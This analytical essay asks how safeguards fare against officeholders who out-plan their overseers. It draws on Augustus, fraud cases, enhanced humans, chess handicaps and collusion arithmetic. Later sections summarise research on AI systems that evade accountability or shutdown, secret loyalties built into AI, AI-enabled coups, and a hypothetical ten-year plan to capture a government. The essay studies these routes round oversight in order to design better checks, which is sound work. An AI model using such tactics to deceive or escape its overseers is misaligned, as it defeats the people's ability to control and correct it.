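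Soldiers had followed Marius, Sulla and Caesar partly because only their general could get them land when they retired. Augustus first paid for the land himself, then set up a military treasury in AD 6 with a gift of 170 million sesterces. That was enough for about 14,000 retirement bonuses of 12,000 sesterces, each worth roughly thirteen years' pay for an ordinary legionary. An inheritance tax paid for the rest. This took away the best offer a rival general could make to his men, and Augustus did it through an ordinary public fund. When the Senate objected to the tax, he proposed one on land and houses instead. The senators protested loudly, then accepted the inheritance tax.

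Augustus could not lawfully leave his position to an heir, because it was only a collection of powers granted to him personally. Instead, he had the Senate give his chosen successor the same powers while he was still alive. Agrippa received them first. Augustus had already made him divorce his wife and marry Augustus's daughter Julia, after his adviser Maecenas reportedly warned that Agrippa was now so powerful that he must either become Augustus's son-in-law or be killed. Agrippa died in 12 BC, and the two grandsons whom Augustus had adopted died young. In AD 4 he adopted his stepson Tiberius. When Augustus died ten years later, Tiberius already had a tribune's power and command of the armies, so any senator who wanted to prevent his succession would have had to object while Augustus was still alive.

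### Foresight or force

Dio treats Augustus's whole career as a plan. He says the emperors took over the powers and names of the republican offices to make it seem that they had only what others had granted them. But he lived two centuries later, under emperors, and knew how events had turned out. His most detailed evidence for a plan is a debate in which Agrippa advises Octavian to restore the Republic and Maecenas advises him to found a monarchy. Burden-Strevens (2023) explains in *The Agrippa-Maecenas Debate* that Dio had no source for the arguments and wrote the debate to give his own account of why Augustus succeeded. Later emperors introduced many of the reforms Maecenas recommends, so Dio presents changes that took generations as one man's programme.

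The speech is still useful evidence of how a senator thought the system worked. Maecenas tells Octavian to limit governors to five years, to make them wait between posts, and to keep magistrates away from armies while they are in office. These were safeguards of the Republic, which Octavian is to apply to everyone except himself.

Suetonius, a biographer of the early second century, writes that Octavian considered restoring the Republic after defeating Antony. If so, he had no fixed plan in 30 BC. His later arrangements also look partly improvised, since he had to revise those of 27 BC in 23 BC and again in 19 BC.

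Tacitus, a senator writing about a century after Augustus, put more weight on force. In his account, Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts, the people with cheap grain and everyone with peace. He met no opposition because "the boldest spirits had fallen in battle, or in the proscription". Tacitus had lived under the tyrannical emperor Domitian and had little sympathy for one-man rule. Scholars usually read the opening of his *Annals* as equating Augustus's supremacy with kingship and contrasting the appearance of power with its reality. Malloch's *The Return of the King* (2022) disputes both readings.

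Augustus's own account is the least reliable on this point. He calls his enemies a faction, pirates or assassins, although the Senate had given several of them commands as lawful as his own.

Modern historians have divided along similar lines. In the nineteenth century, Theodor Mommsen treated Augustus's position as a legal one, with defined powers inside the republican system. Ronald Syme's *The Roman Revolution*, published in 1939 when dictators ruled much of Europe, described him as a faction leader who seized power by bloodshed and used the constitution to disguise it. Many later scholars stress that the disguise was useful because emperors who behaved like fellow citizens kept the cooperation of the senators they needed to run the empire.

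Syme's view explains the early steps best. Until 30 BC Octavian used soldiers to get past every important check. He was also lucky. Both consuls died at Mutina, and Antony did most of the winning at Philippi in 42 BC, where they defeated Brutus and his fellow assassin Cassius. Agrippa later won the decisive naval battles. The generals were going to fight until one was left, and whoever it was would have looked like an exceptional planner. Octavian looks like one because he won all four of his main wars, which would have had a 1 in 16 chance of happening if each had been an even contest.

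Augustus came to power by winning a civil war, but that victory doesn't explain how he kept power for another 44 years. Sulla and Caesar had also won civil wars, and neither held power for long.

| | Sulla | Caesar | Augustus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after victory | Dictator with no time limit | Dictator for ten years, then for life | Consul, then separate powers |
| Defeated rivals | Killed many | Pardoned many, including Brutus | Killed many by 42 BC, spared more later |
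| Protection | Armed followers | Dismissed his bodyguard | Permanent guard on double pay |
| End | Resigned and died in 78 BC | Murdered in 44 BC | Died in AD 14, aged 75 |
| Afterwards | Opponents undid most of his reforms | More than a decade of intermittent civil war | Tiberius succeeded him |

Comparing Caesar with Augustus only partly supports the usual lesson that Caesar died because he ruled openly, since Augustus, unlike Caesar, had also killed his rivals and kept a guard. Sulla ruled openly too, and he died of natural causes with his rivals already dead. Augustus's republican forms did not stop people from plotting against him.

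Romans had fought one another for most of the two decades before 30 BC, and many would accept almost any ruler who ended the fighting. Augustus also lived so long that hardly anyone alive at his death had known the Republic as an adult. A man who was 20 when Brutus died at Philippi would have been 75 by then.

The best evidence of Augustus's foresight is that he turned down power. He refused a dictatorship that a crowd was demanding, and he left a defeated rival as chief priest for more than twenty years. A man relying on force alone had no reason to do either. Unlike Caesar, he seems to have judged correctly which titles would unite the nobles against him. This probably made his rule safer and more durable, but he could take his time over these choices because he already controlled the army.

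In the extract *How Augustus Undermined the Constitution of Rome*, Gibbon concluded that only nobles and commoners with their own weapons and assemblies can protect a free constitution from an ambitious prince. But in the century before Augustus, Roman nobles had plenty of armed men and used them against one another.

The more useful lesson for a designer is that the Republic limited each office carefully but had no effective limit on how many powers one person could combine, or on holding a power without its office. Caesar had already sat with the tribunes and Pompey had governed Spain from near Rome, so a less able man than Augustus with the same army might also have found this gap.

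The case is therefore limited evidence about better planners. It shows that a skilled planner with overwhelming force can use lawful forms for his own ends and win consent that force alone might not have kept. It does not show that planning would have been enough without the army. Octavian's opponents were not easy to outwit. Cicero, who had decades more political experience, also had a plan, but it failed largely because he did not control the soldiers.

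## What a planning advantage changes

A planning advantage means being better than one's overseers at foreseeing and shaping what they will do. It combines several skills, and Augustus and others in earlier sections had some of them.

| Skill | What it lets an officeholder do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Predict how overseers will react, several steps ahead | Augustus turned down a dictatorship that would have made him enemies |
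| Reading people | Judge who will help and who will object | A cashier works out that a tired manager will share the combination |
| Persuasion | Get people to agree | Snowden satisfied a colleague who asked about his files |
| Concealment | Keep overseers from noticing | Kerviel entered fictitious trades |
| Finding gaps in rules | Reach a forbidden result by a permitted route | Augustus took a tribune's powers without becoming a tribune |

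Someone can have one of these skills and lack another. Kerviel knew what the back office would check and when, but he didn't foresee that the accountants would work from an old copy of the data. A planning advantage is also relative to the overseers' ability, so it shrinks if they improve.

### Why people ask this about enhanced humans

Auditors and judges have always dealt with some very clever people, but the proposals for enhancing human intelligence involve gains large enough to take people outside the range institutions have experience with. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for a risk to humanity's survival.) About 1 person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or more. A gain of 50 points would take someone from 150 to 200, and the usual bell curve predicts a score that high in fewer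 than 1 person in 10 billion.

Nobody can do this yet. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most likely method is reprogenetics, which means choosing or altering the genes of future children. In the discussion below his essay, one participant thought that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong method within five to ten years, after which the children would have to grow up. Another estimated about 50 years for the whole process but called that a wild guess.

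Much of the interest in making humans smarter comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that an AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone unless someone first learned how to make it safe. They doubt that people at today's level of ability can learn this. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, suggests shutting down the AI companies and giving enhanced researchers years or decades to work on the problem. Somebody would then have to oversee researchers cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, whose work could give them enormous power.

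Benson-Tilsen lists reasons society might be worse at regulating such people. Others might not understand their actions, or notice when they were lying, mistaken or overconfident. Punishing them might be harder. Arguments and moral teaching that worked on earlier generations might not work on them. They might also lack friends of similar ability.

He supports enhancement and works on it, and he wrote the list to test his own position. He warns that many of the reasons, as stated in the essay, don't match his beliefs. He also offers no data, since there are no such people to study. The point about lying is still plausible, because people judge whether a story is true partly by asking whether they could have made it up, and a much better planner could make up more.

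One commenter doubted that strategic ability rises much with intelligence. He estimated that 11 million people have IQs above 145 and argued that almost none of them are doing anything about the dangers of AI. Others in the discussion thought his estimate was too high. A bigger problem is that what clever people choose to work on is weak evidence of how well they would plan for something they wanted.

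In a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that wide access would help because majorities usually regulate the few people who break their rules. If only a few people had the technology, they might escape regulation, but if everyone had it, the majority would also become better at regulating. This is a good answer in the long run, but a genetic method would not enhance people who were already adults, so the first enhanced 30-year-olds would answer to unenhanced superiors in their fifties. However, they would start in junior posts, where misjudging their character would do less harm.

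Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They think the remaining problems are manageable if these people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. They also call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab.

Choosing visibly altruistic people is a form of screening, and someone who reads people well can pass an interview that an honest but awkward person fails. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about enhancing adults with brain implants, suggests instead choosing people with long careers of helping others and interviewing their friends and relatives, though it concedes that this still means trusting someone to be good. A long career is hard to fake, especially if it came before the enhancement, but someone whose parents chose their genes has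 no record from before enhancement.

Slow enhancement helps because overseers can watch what each small gain does before allowing the next. The institution is the least developed part of the plan, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what would make it well designed. The brain-implant essay proposes enhancing several people together, in case one of them goes wrong. But Benson-Tilsen warns that an early group might become close-knit, make the same mistakes and check one another less. Ten enhanced colleagues who trust one another completely may be little safer than one, because their failures can share a cause.

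### When several checks depend on the same judgement

A planner who gets past one check may still fail at another. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that overseers lose this protection when the officeholder is far more capable than they are. Rost's officeholder is an imaginary AI system, more capable than any person or institution, with a limited role in government such as monitoring a treaty. Rost asks whether it could meet six requirements:

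- **Legitimacy:** citizens can follow and accept the reasons for its decisions.
- **Accountability:** it must explain itself to a body that can penalize it.
- **Non-domination:** people can contest its decisions, so it can't interfere with them at will.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Subsidiarity:** it handles only what lower levels of government can't.
- **Resilience:** the rest of government keeps working if it fails.

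Existing institutions can fail one of these requirements and still meet the others. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still see whether it has met its inflation target, question its governors and replace them. In Rost's AI case, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together because all three depend on overseers who can judge what the system is doing. People need to understand the system's reasons to accept them, assess its performance to hold it to account, and recognize a bad decision to contest it. The other requirements fail for separate reasons. For example, legislatures may keep giving a successful system more work until it has outgrown its original role.

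Adding more checks of the same kind helps very little when an officeholder can defeat them all at once, or when one cause can corrupt colleagues together. If the officeholder can mislead the overseers in a way that defeats every check half the time, the abuse succeeds at least half the time, however many checks there are.

This carries over only partly to enhanced humans. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that no human mind could follow. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a patient reader can follow it because reader and judge have the same kind of mind. The same is probably true of an enhanced person's plan. But overseers are often busy and may not take the time to follow it. Staff at Société Générale had the same kind of mind as Kerviel, yet they accepted his explanation without understanding it.

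Penalties carry over better to enhanced humans. Rost notes that replacing an official has no equivalent when the official isn't a person, but an employer can dismiss an enhanced human, and a court can imprison one. Rost also assumes a single AI system, and says the analysis would change if several systems with different aims checked one another. Enhanced humans could also check one another if they were not all friends.

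Overseers of people usually judge by results when they can't follow the reasoning, and this may be their weakest point. Rost points out that a far better planner can shape the measures overseers use. An ordinary person can sometimes do this too. Barings judged Nick Leeson by profits he had recorded himself.

Rost also gives the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. He dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the office worked because the dictator's advantage was limited, the community expected him to give up power, and he would have suffered for keeping it. In Rost's view, all of these weaken when overseers can't assess the officeholder. But the six-month limit on a dictator's term did not require anyone to understand his plans. Someone still had to act when the term ran out, but any senator could tell when that was.

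### What intelligence can't change

Some limits hold no matter how clever the opponent is. Suppose a warehouse has two rooms and a night guard who has time to check only one. A thief can steal $300 worth of goods from room A or $100 worth from room B, but gets nothing if the guard checks the room he chose.

Suppose the guard draws a ball from a bag each night and checks room A with probability 3/4 and room B otherwise. Robbing room A then brings the thief 1/4 × $300 = $75 on average, and robbing room B brings him 3/4 × $100 = $75. No plan can bring him more than $75 on average, even if he knows the probabilities, because he can't know tonight's draw.

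Suppose the guard instead picks a room by mood, still choosing A three nights in four, and the thief has learned to read him. The thief always robs the room the guard will skip, so he takes $300 on one night in four and $100 on the other three, an average of $150 a night. Reading the guard doubles the thief's income, and choosing the room by drawing from the bag of balls removes the whole gain. The Athenians used chance in a similar way when they assigned jurors to courts on the morning of a trial.

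The mathematician John von Neumann proved a general result of this kind, the minimax theorem, in 1928. It covers games between two players who each have a finite number of options, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a way of playing, often one that involves chance, that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. Secret sharing also offers a guarantee. If it takes two shares to recover a secret, a person with only one share learns nothing about the secret from it, however intelligent they are.

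These guarantees cover only the moves in the model. The thief could persuade the owner that night checks cost too much, or find out where the guard keeps the bag and weight one of the balls. He could also offer the guard half of whatever he steals, but the theorem holds only if the two are opponents. Someone with one share of a secret can talk another holder into lending theirs. An officeholder with a planning advantage would be unusually good at finding moves like these, so a designer can prove that a rule is safe in the model and still be wrong about whether it makes the office safe.

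The guarantee is also useful only to someone who can work out how to play. The guard can do this with a few lines of algebra. Chess, like the guard's game, is finite, and one side's win is the other's loss, so a player who starts far enough ahead has a strategy that wins against anyone. But no one can calculate that strategy in full unless only a few pieces are left.

### Chess with missing pieces

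Handicap games, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, show how much of a lead a weaker player needs. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any human. He put his own rating at about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master and 3549 for the program. On those ratings, he would beat it without a handicap about once in 1.3 million games.

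When the program started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. He avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could, which simplified the position and made his lead relatively larger. He concluded that a much weaker player can win with enough extra resources. But when the program started without a rook instead, it won nearly every game, and he needed about 50 games to win one.

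A planner could do better than these results show, because Stockfish calculates as if its opponent will reply with the best moves. A commenter on a second copy of the post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, pointed to a version of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that its developers trained against a model of strong human players. This version takes risks that would fail against a perfect opponent but often work against people.

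*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with the usual search method, Leela's handicap play improved as it examined more positions, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it played more like the strongest ordinary programs, which are worse at handicap games. The best limit was about 800 positions per move when Leela played without a queen and 10,000 when it played without a rook. A new search method removed the problem and added about 150 rating points. In chess, at least, planning against a perfect opponent is a different skill from exploiting a fallible one.

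Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's handicap games, has published many results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games for prize money, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight.

| Leela starts without | Opponents | Main time per player | Leela's result |
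|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Its queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes | Lost 14 to 20 |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, though several other grandmasters and at least nine international masters tried. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost 14 to 2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it gave up a rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

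People did much better against Leela when they had more time. Kaufman estimates that Leela without a rook played at a rating of about 2900 against people with three minutes each, and about 2300 against people with 90 minutes. Leela moved quickly in both cases. Even with 90 minutes, a human needed near-perfect play to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another program, and some players lost with more than 90 per cent. Leela usually reduced the human's lead gradually until one serious mistake made the game close.

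An advantage also helps only someone who can use it. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father played without a queen. He quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a strong master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Giving legislators more powers over a clever official may likewise do little if they don't know how to use them.

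### Why politics is harder on the overseers

In chess, both players can see the whole board and know they are playing. As titotal says, the real world has secrets, new technologies, far more possible strategies, and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. An overseer with far more police or money than an officeholder may not know that the officeholder is planning anything until it is too late to use that advantage.

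Other differences favour the overseers. They can start with an advantage far larger than an extra queen, and they can change the rules during the game. Leela's handicap programs had also played more than a million games online by December 2025, and their developers used the results to improve them. Intelligence helps a planner learn from experience, but even a very intelligent planner can't rehearse taking over a government a million times, and one failure may end in prison.

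The most important difference from chess may be that people can change sides. Octavian won over Lepidus's soldiers in 36 BC, which removed a rival and added to his own army. A safeguard that depends on several people is weaker against someone who can recruit them.

The recruitment formula in the section on collusion, *q*/(*q* + *r*), gives a rough idea of how much weaker. Suppose a better planner raises *q*, the chance that a colleague joins, from 0.01 to 0.1 by choosing whom to ask and making a better case. He also lowers *r*, the chance that a colleague reports him, from 0.3 to 0.05 by avoiding those who would.

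| Plotter | *q* | *r* | Plot needing one partner | Plot needing two partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| More persuasive | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 6% |
| Better at avoiding reports | 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% | 3% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 44% |

A plot would have to require at least nine partners for the better planner's chance of success to fall below 3 per cent, which is the ordinary plotter's chance with one partner. Requiring more people still works, but a rule designed for ordinary plotters would have to require many more people to be as effective against the better planner. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured how much intelligence changes *q* or *r* in a real workplace.

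The best evidence on persuasion far above the usual human level comes from AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's views on British policies 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. An enhanced human would still type at human speed, and changing a stranger's opinion is much easier than getting a colleague to commit a crime.

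A good planner may not need to ask anyone to commit a crime. The formula counts partners who know what they are joining. If an officeholder can make each step look like routine work, colleagues may help without knowing about the plot, and *r* falls almost to zero because they see nothing to report. In 27 BC, Augustus asked the senators only to vote for a ten-year command, so he didn't need them to join a conspiracy.

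## Which safeguards could hold against a better planner

Some safeguards don't depend on colleagues reporting a plot. A designer can sort safeguards by whether an officeholder would have to overcome a physical or mathematical limit, other people's interests, or other people's judgement to get past them.

### What each safeguard depends on

Safeguards that rely on physical or mathematical limits should hold longest against a better planner. The launch switches in a Minuteman control centre are 12 feet apart, so one person can't reach both, however clever he is. Safeguards that rely on rivals' interests should hold next longest, because an officeholder who wants a rival's help has to offer him something he values or frighten him, and both take effort or resources. Safeguards that rely on judgement should fail first. If a minister blocks only what looks harmful, the officeholder just has to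 make his plan look harmless, which takes little effort and is what a better planner does best.

| Safeguard | Depends mainly on | Where a better planner would push |
|---|---|---|
| Distant switches, secret sharing | Physical or mathematical limits | The people who hold the keys or shares |
| Rival branches | Each side's interest in resisting the other | A deal that suits both sides |
| Term limit or expiry date | A calendar, and people willing to enforce it | Successors, rule changes, renewals |
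| Compartmentalization | Limits on access, and someone's judgement of who needs what | Guessing the rest from a part |
| Two-person rule | The partner's honesty and judgement | Persuasion |
| Veto | Judgement of a proposal's effects | Harm that shows up late |

This ranking has exceptions. The German Enigma cipher machine of the Second World War had more than 100 million million million possible settings, far too many to try. Polish and British codebreakers read its messages anyway, partly because operators repeated themselves and used stock phrases. The Germans didn't find out, so they kept trusting the machine. And judgement can hold up well when the question is easy, such as whether a Roman dictator's six months were over.

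Most safeguards depend on several things and are about as strong as the weakest of them. A thief with one guess at a lock with 10,000 possible codes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it. But if he also has a 1 in 5 chance of talking the keeper into revealing the code, a lock with a million possible codes would protect the contents hardly any better.

### Partners the planner can't choose

Two-person control works until the second person agrees to help or believes a false explanation. A designer can make persuasion harder by controlling who the second person is.

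If a computer draws partners at random each morning from a staff of 50, a planner who has recruited one colleague has a 1 in 49 chance of being paired with her on a given day. This is good protection if he must act on that day, as someone trying to bribe an Athenian jury had to, but poor protection if he can wait until they are paired.

| Partners needed | Accomplices recruited | Chance that they are his partners on a given day | Chance at least once in 250 working days |
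|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.09% | 19% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.005% | 1.3% |

The better planner in the earlier recruitment example had a 44 per cent chance of finding two willing partners before anyone reported him, and that would be his chance of success if he could pick his own co-signers. Under the random draw, his best plan would be to recruit three or four people and wait, which would succeed about 14 per cent of the time within a year. Random assignment helps more when the rule also requires several partners.

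A designer could instead hide the second person's identity, so that the planner doesn't know whom to approach. But a hidden partner usually sees only paperwork, and Kerviel's paperwork satisfied the people who checked it. Hidden partners suit acts done entirely on paper, such as a payment, but not work on a warhead, which needs someone in the room who can recognize sabotage.

The most promising safeguard is to have officeholders watched by people who gain by catching them. Political parties, for example, send observers to watch votes being counted, and the observers don't need to be honest as long as they want the other side to lose. To get around them, a planner has to find a deal that benefits both sides. California's Democrats and Republicans made such a deal in 2001, when they agreed on electoral boundaries that protected each other's incumbents. In 2004, none of the 153 congressional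 and legislative seats on the ballot changed party.

### What a planner can work out from a part

Dividing a secret among several people protects it less against someone who is good at guessing the missing parts. Suppose a secret consists of ten yes-or-no facts, and an officeholder knows five. If he guesses the others by tossing a coin, he has a 3 per cent chance of getting them all right. If he can guess each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, his chance is 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 77 per cent.

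Secrets about nature are the hardest to protect in this way, because other people can discover them independently. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets and asked them to design an atomic bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory thought credible. A random code split by Shamir's method can't be worked out from public sources.

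Compartments can also help the planner, because his overseers may each see only part of what he is doing. At least one overseer needs to see all of it, and the planner then has the most to gain from deceiving that person.

### Vetoes and late harm

A veto holder may not recognize a harm until it is too late to prevent, so a planner can propose plans that bring benefits this year but do harm ten years later. The veto holder can refuse whatever he doesn't understand, since he doesn't need to find the flaw in a plan to reject it, but he will then reject many good plans as well.

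A minister can be more selective about which steps to approve by asking how hard each would be to undo. He may not be able to tell whether a new agency is a good idea, but he can usually tell whether next year's parliament could abolish it by an ordinary vote. If it could, he can approve the agency with less risk.

### Letting power end by itself

A planner can get around a term limit by choosing his successor or rewriting the rule, as many presidents have done, but he has to act by a known date, while his opponents are watching.

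Thomas Jefferson also saw an advantage of default expiry over removal. In December 1787 he warned Madison that voters would always re-elect a president if the constitution allowed it, making him "an officer for life". The letter is in Teaching American History's *The Jefferson Madison Exchange*. Jefferson also predicted that a president who narrowly lost would claim fraud and keep hold of the government.

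In September 1789 Jefferson went much further. He argued that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, his estimate of how long a generation stays in the majority, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right", according to Liberty Fund's *Thomas Jefferson on whether the American Constitution is binding*. He did not think a later generation's power to repeal laws was equivalent to expiry, because factions, bribery and the many checks on new legislation stand in the way of repeal. If a bad law needed renewal, the same obstacles would make it harder to keep.

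A planner's talent for confusing people is less useful when authority expires unless it is renewed. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators want to keep an official, 40 want to remove him, and he has left the other 20 so unsure that they abstain. If removing him takes 51 votes, creating that doubt is enough to keep him in office. If his authority ends unless 51 legislators vote to renew it, he must also win over 11 of the 20 who are unsure.

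Madison replied to Jefferson in February 1790, according to Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025). He feared that a government so often up for renewal would lose the respect that age gives institutions, and that a renewal might one day fail and leave the country with no government. This is a strong objection to putting an expiry date on a whole constitution, but a much weaker one for a single office or emergency power, because the rest of the government would keep working.

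An expired power also has to stop working in practice. Teaching American History's *The Madison-Jefferson Exchange on the Ratification and the Bill of Rights* reprints Jefferson's proposal for an article under which all American troops would "stand ipso facto disbanded" when the pay Congress had last voted for them ran out. The Constitution's milder version forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Under either rule, a commander who wanted to keep his army past the date would need another source of money. Octavian, for example, raised his first army at his own expense.

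A planner can also make himself so useful that people want to renew his powers. The Senate renewed Augustus's command five times. Expiry dates stop officeholders who rely on other people's inaction, but not those who can win each renewal vote.

### Setting superior officeholders against one another

If an officeholder's reasoning is too advanced for people to follow, they could appoint an equally capable person to watch him. Farrant and Paganelli find this principle in Hume, who thought two knaves were better than one because each checks the other. Neither has to be good, but they must want different things, and each must be able to recognize what the other is trying to do.

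Overseers can notice a disagreement between planners more easily than they can judge the plans. If two brilliant advisers disagree, a minister may have no idea who is right, but he knows to be careful. He can adopt a rule that nothing irreversible happens until they agree, though the rule fails if they have made a deal to agree.

The main reply is Benson-Tilsen's warning that the first enhanced people might form a close-knit group. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that society might trust such a group too much, and that its members might be unusually able to persuade society to let them do something dangerous. A government would find it hard to reject unanimous advice from the cleverest people alive, even if they agreed only because they had attended the same school. Choosing rivals from different countries, professions and age groups would help, though there may be few to choose from at first.

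Rewards for exposing collusion can also deter it. If two officeholders could steal 100 and split it equally, either would do better by accepting the plan and then exposing it for a reward of more than 50. With four officeholders, each share is only 25, so a smaller reward is enough, and more people could claim it. This works only if each expects to receive the reward, and it may fail among friends who value one another's company more than any sum an employer would offer.

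Rivalry can also end with one winner, as it did among Octavian, Antony and Lepidus. Rivals keep checking one another only if none can destroy the others, which is a good reason not to give any of them control of soldiers.

### Needing many people's cooperation

Rulers also face a check that appears in no constitution, which is that they need other people to do the work. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused his orders, and lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law within hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits the refusals with probably preventing a greater catastrophe. (Forethought is a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

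This check relies on the judgement of so many people that a planner has trouble managing them all. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. A plot that needs 500 people then has a 0.7 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 61 per cent for one that needs 50 and 95 per cent for one that needs 5.

A skilled planner can sometimes get people to cooperate without asking them. In AXRP's 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the Forethought researcher draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. According to Singh, soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another, so a plotter has to convince each of them that the others have already joined. He seizes a radio station and announces that he has won. He may also gather the senior generals, tell them that everyone present has agreed,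 and let each one notice that nobody objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest do nothing.

A ruler can also lose people's cooperation after taking power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced widespread dissatisfaction and then handed power back to a more democratic one.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. They are writing about systems better than the best human experts at such things as strategy, weapons design and hacking, well beyond what existed in April 2025. They see three dangers:

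- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that put his orders first.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its systems build successors that secretly obey him, and the armed forces later buy them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and so gain a planning advantage over everyone else.

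In the arithmetic above, replacing people with machines cuts the number of participants a plot needs from 500 towards 5. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government can't treat its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Machines have no such communities. AI surveillance might also let a state stop protests before they grow, which would weaken the threat of revolt.

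*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) replies to such arguments in general that concentrated power does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one must also explain why the available ways of correcting mistakes would fail. Davidson and his colleagues do offer an explanation, which is that the people a leader would replace are the ones who could have refused. Their case is weaker where it assumes that armies would accept machines that obey one person, because generals have reasons to resist that, including keeping their jobs. The three researchers answer that a war could rush the decision, and that the head of state is often the lawful commander already.

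Another reply is that machines could be better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders, which many soldiers have carried out. An AI system trained to follow the law would not fear a court martial or wait to see what its comrades did. But it can be difficult to decide what the law requires when officials disagree. Forethought considers training military systems to defer to a committee and points out that the committee could then stage a coup. A country's highest court can't stage a coup today, because soldiers would ignore an absurd ruling.

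Training also gives a few people influence over a whole army at once. If one company's system runs every vehicle, one hidden instruction corrupts them all, whereas a plotter has to win over human commanders separately or trick them into thinking that he has already won. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends measures much like the older safeguards: several competing suppliers, separate teams for each stage of development, approval by several officers for large operations, and an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. The off-switch is the closest of these to a physical limit, so by the ranking above it should be the hardest to get past by persuasion, if the right people control it.

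It is less clear who would keep these rules in place. According to Forethought, the US Defense Department could withdraw its directive on autonomous weapons at any time. Davidson and his colleagues accept that a determined leader might remove many of their safeguards, but think many people seize power only when they get an easy chance. That seems right for some officeholders, but it offers little reassurance about a patient planner.

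Refusal has also mattered to nuclear safety. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. Keeping people in posts where they can refuse slows armies down, and armies competing with one another may not accept the delay.

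### An adviser with a ten-year plan

Suppose a prime minister hires an adviser who is far better at planning than anyone else in the government. The adviser has no formal power, and nobody can fully assess her advice. She wants to control the government in ten years' time, whoever wins the elections.

1. **Years 1 and 2.** She makes forecasts that anyone can check, and they are nearly always right.
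2. **Years 3 and 4.** She recommends able people for senior posts, and they know whom to thank.
3. **Years 5 and 6.** After a banking crisis that she predicted, ministers set up an office to coordinate their departments, which she designs.
4. **Years 7 and 8.** The office starts drafting decisions. Ministers sign the drafts because checking them takes weeks and the earlier ones were good.
5. **Years 9 and 10.** Parliament passes a bill that makes the office permanent and independent of ministers. Her allies run it.

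Every step is lawful, and most of them are useful. Safeguards designed for people who hold keys or sign orders barely touch her.

| Safeguard | What it would stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Nothing, since she only gives advice | The whole plan |
| Compartmentalization | Advice outside her own subject | Her influence within it |
| Ministers' veto | Steps whose purpose they recognize | Steps that look useful |
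| Five-year limit on advisers | Her own work on the drafts and the bill | Her appointees, and private phone calls |
| Five-year expiry for the new office | An office that lasts because nobody closes it | A renewal that ministers want |
| Rival adviser | Steps the rival spots and ministers take seriously | Steps that both advisers favour |
| Need for officials' cooperation | Orders that are plainly unlawful | Routine work |

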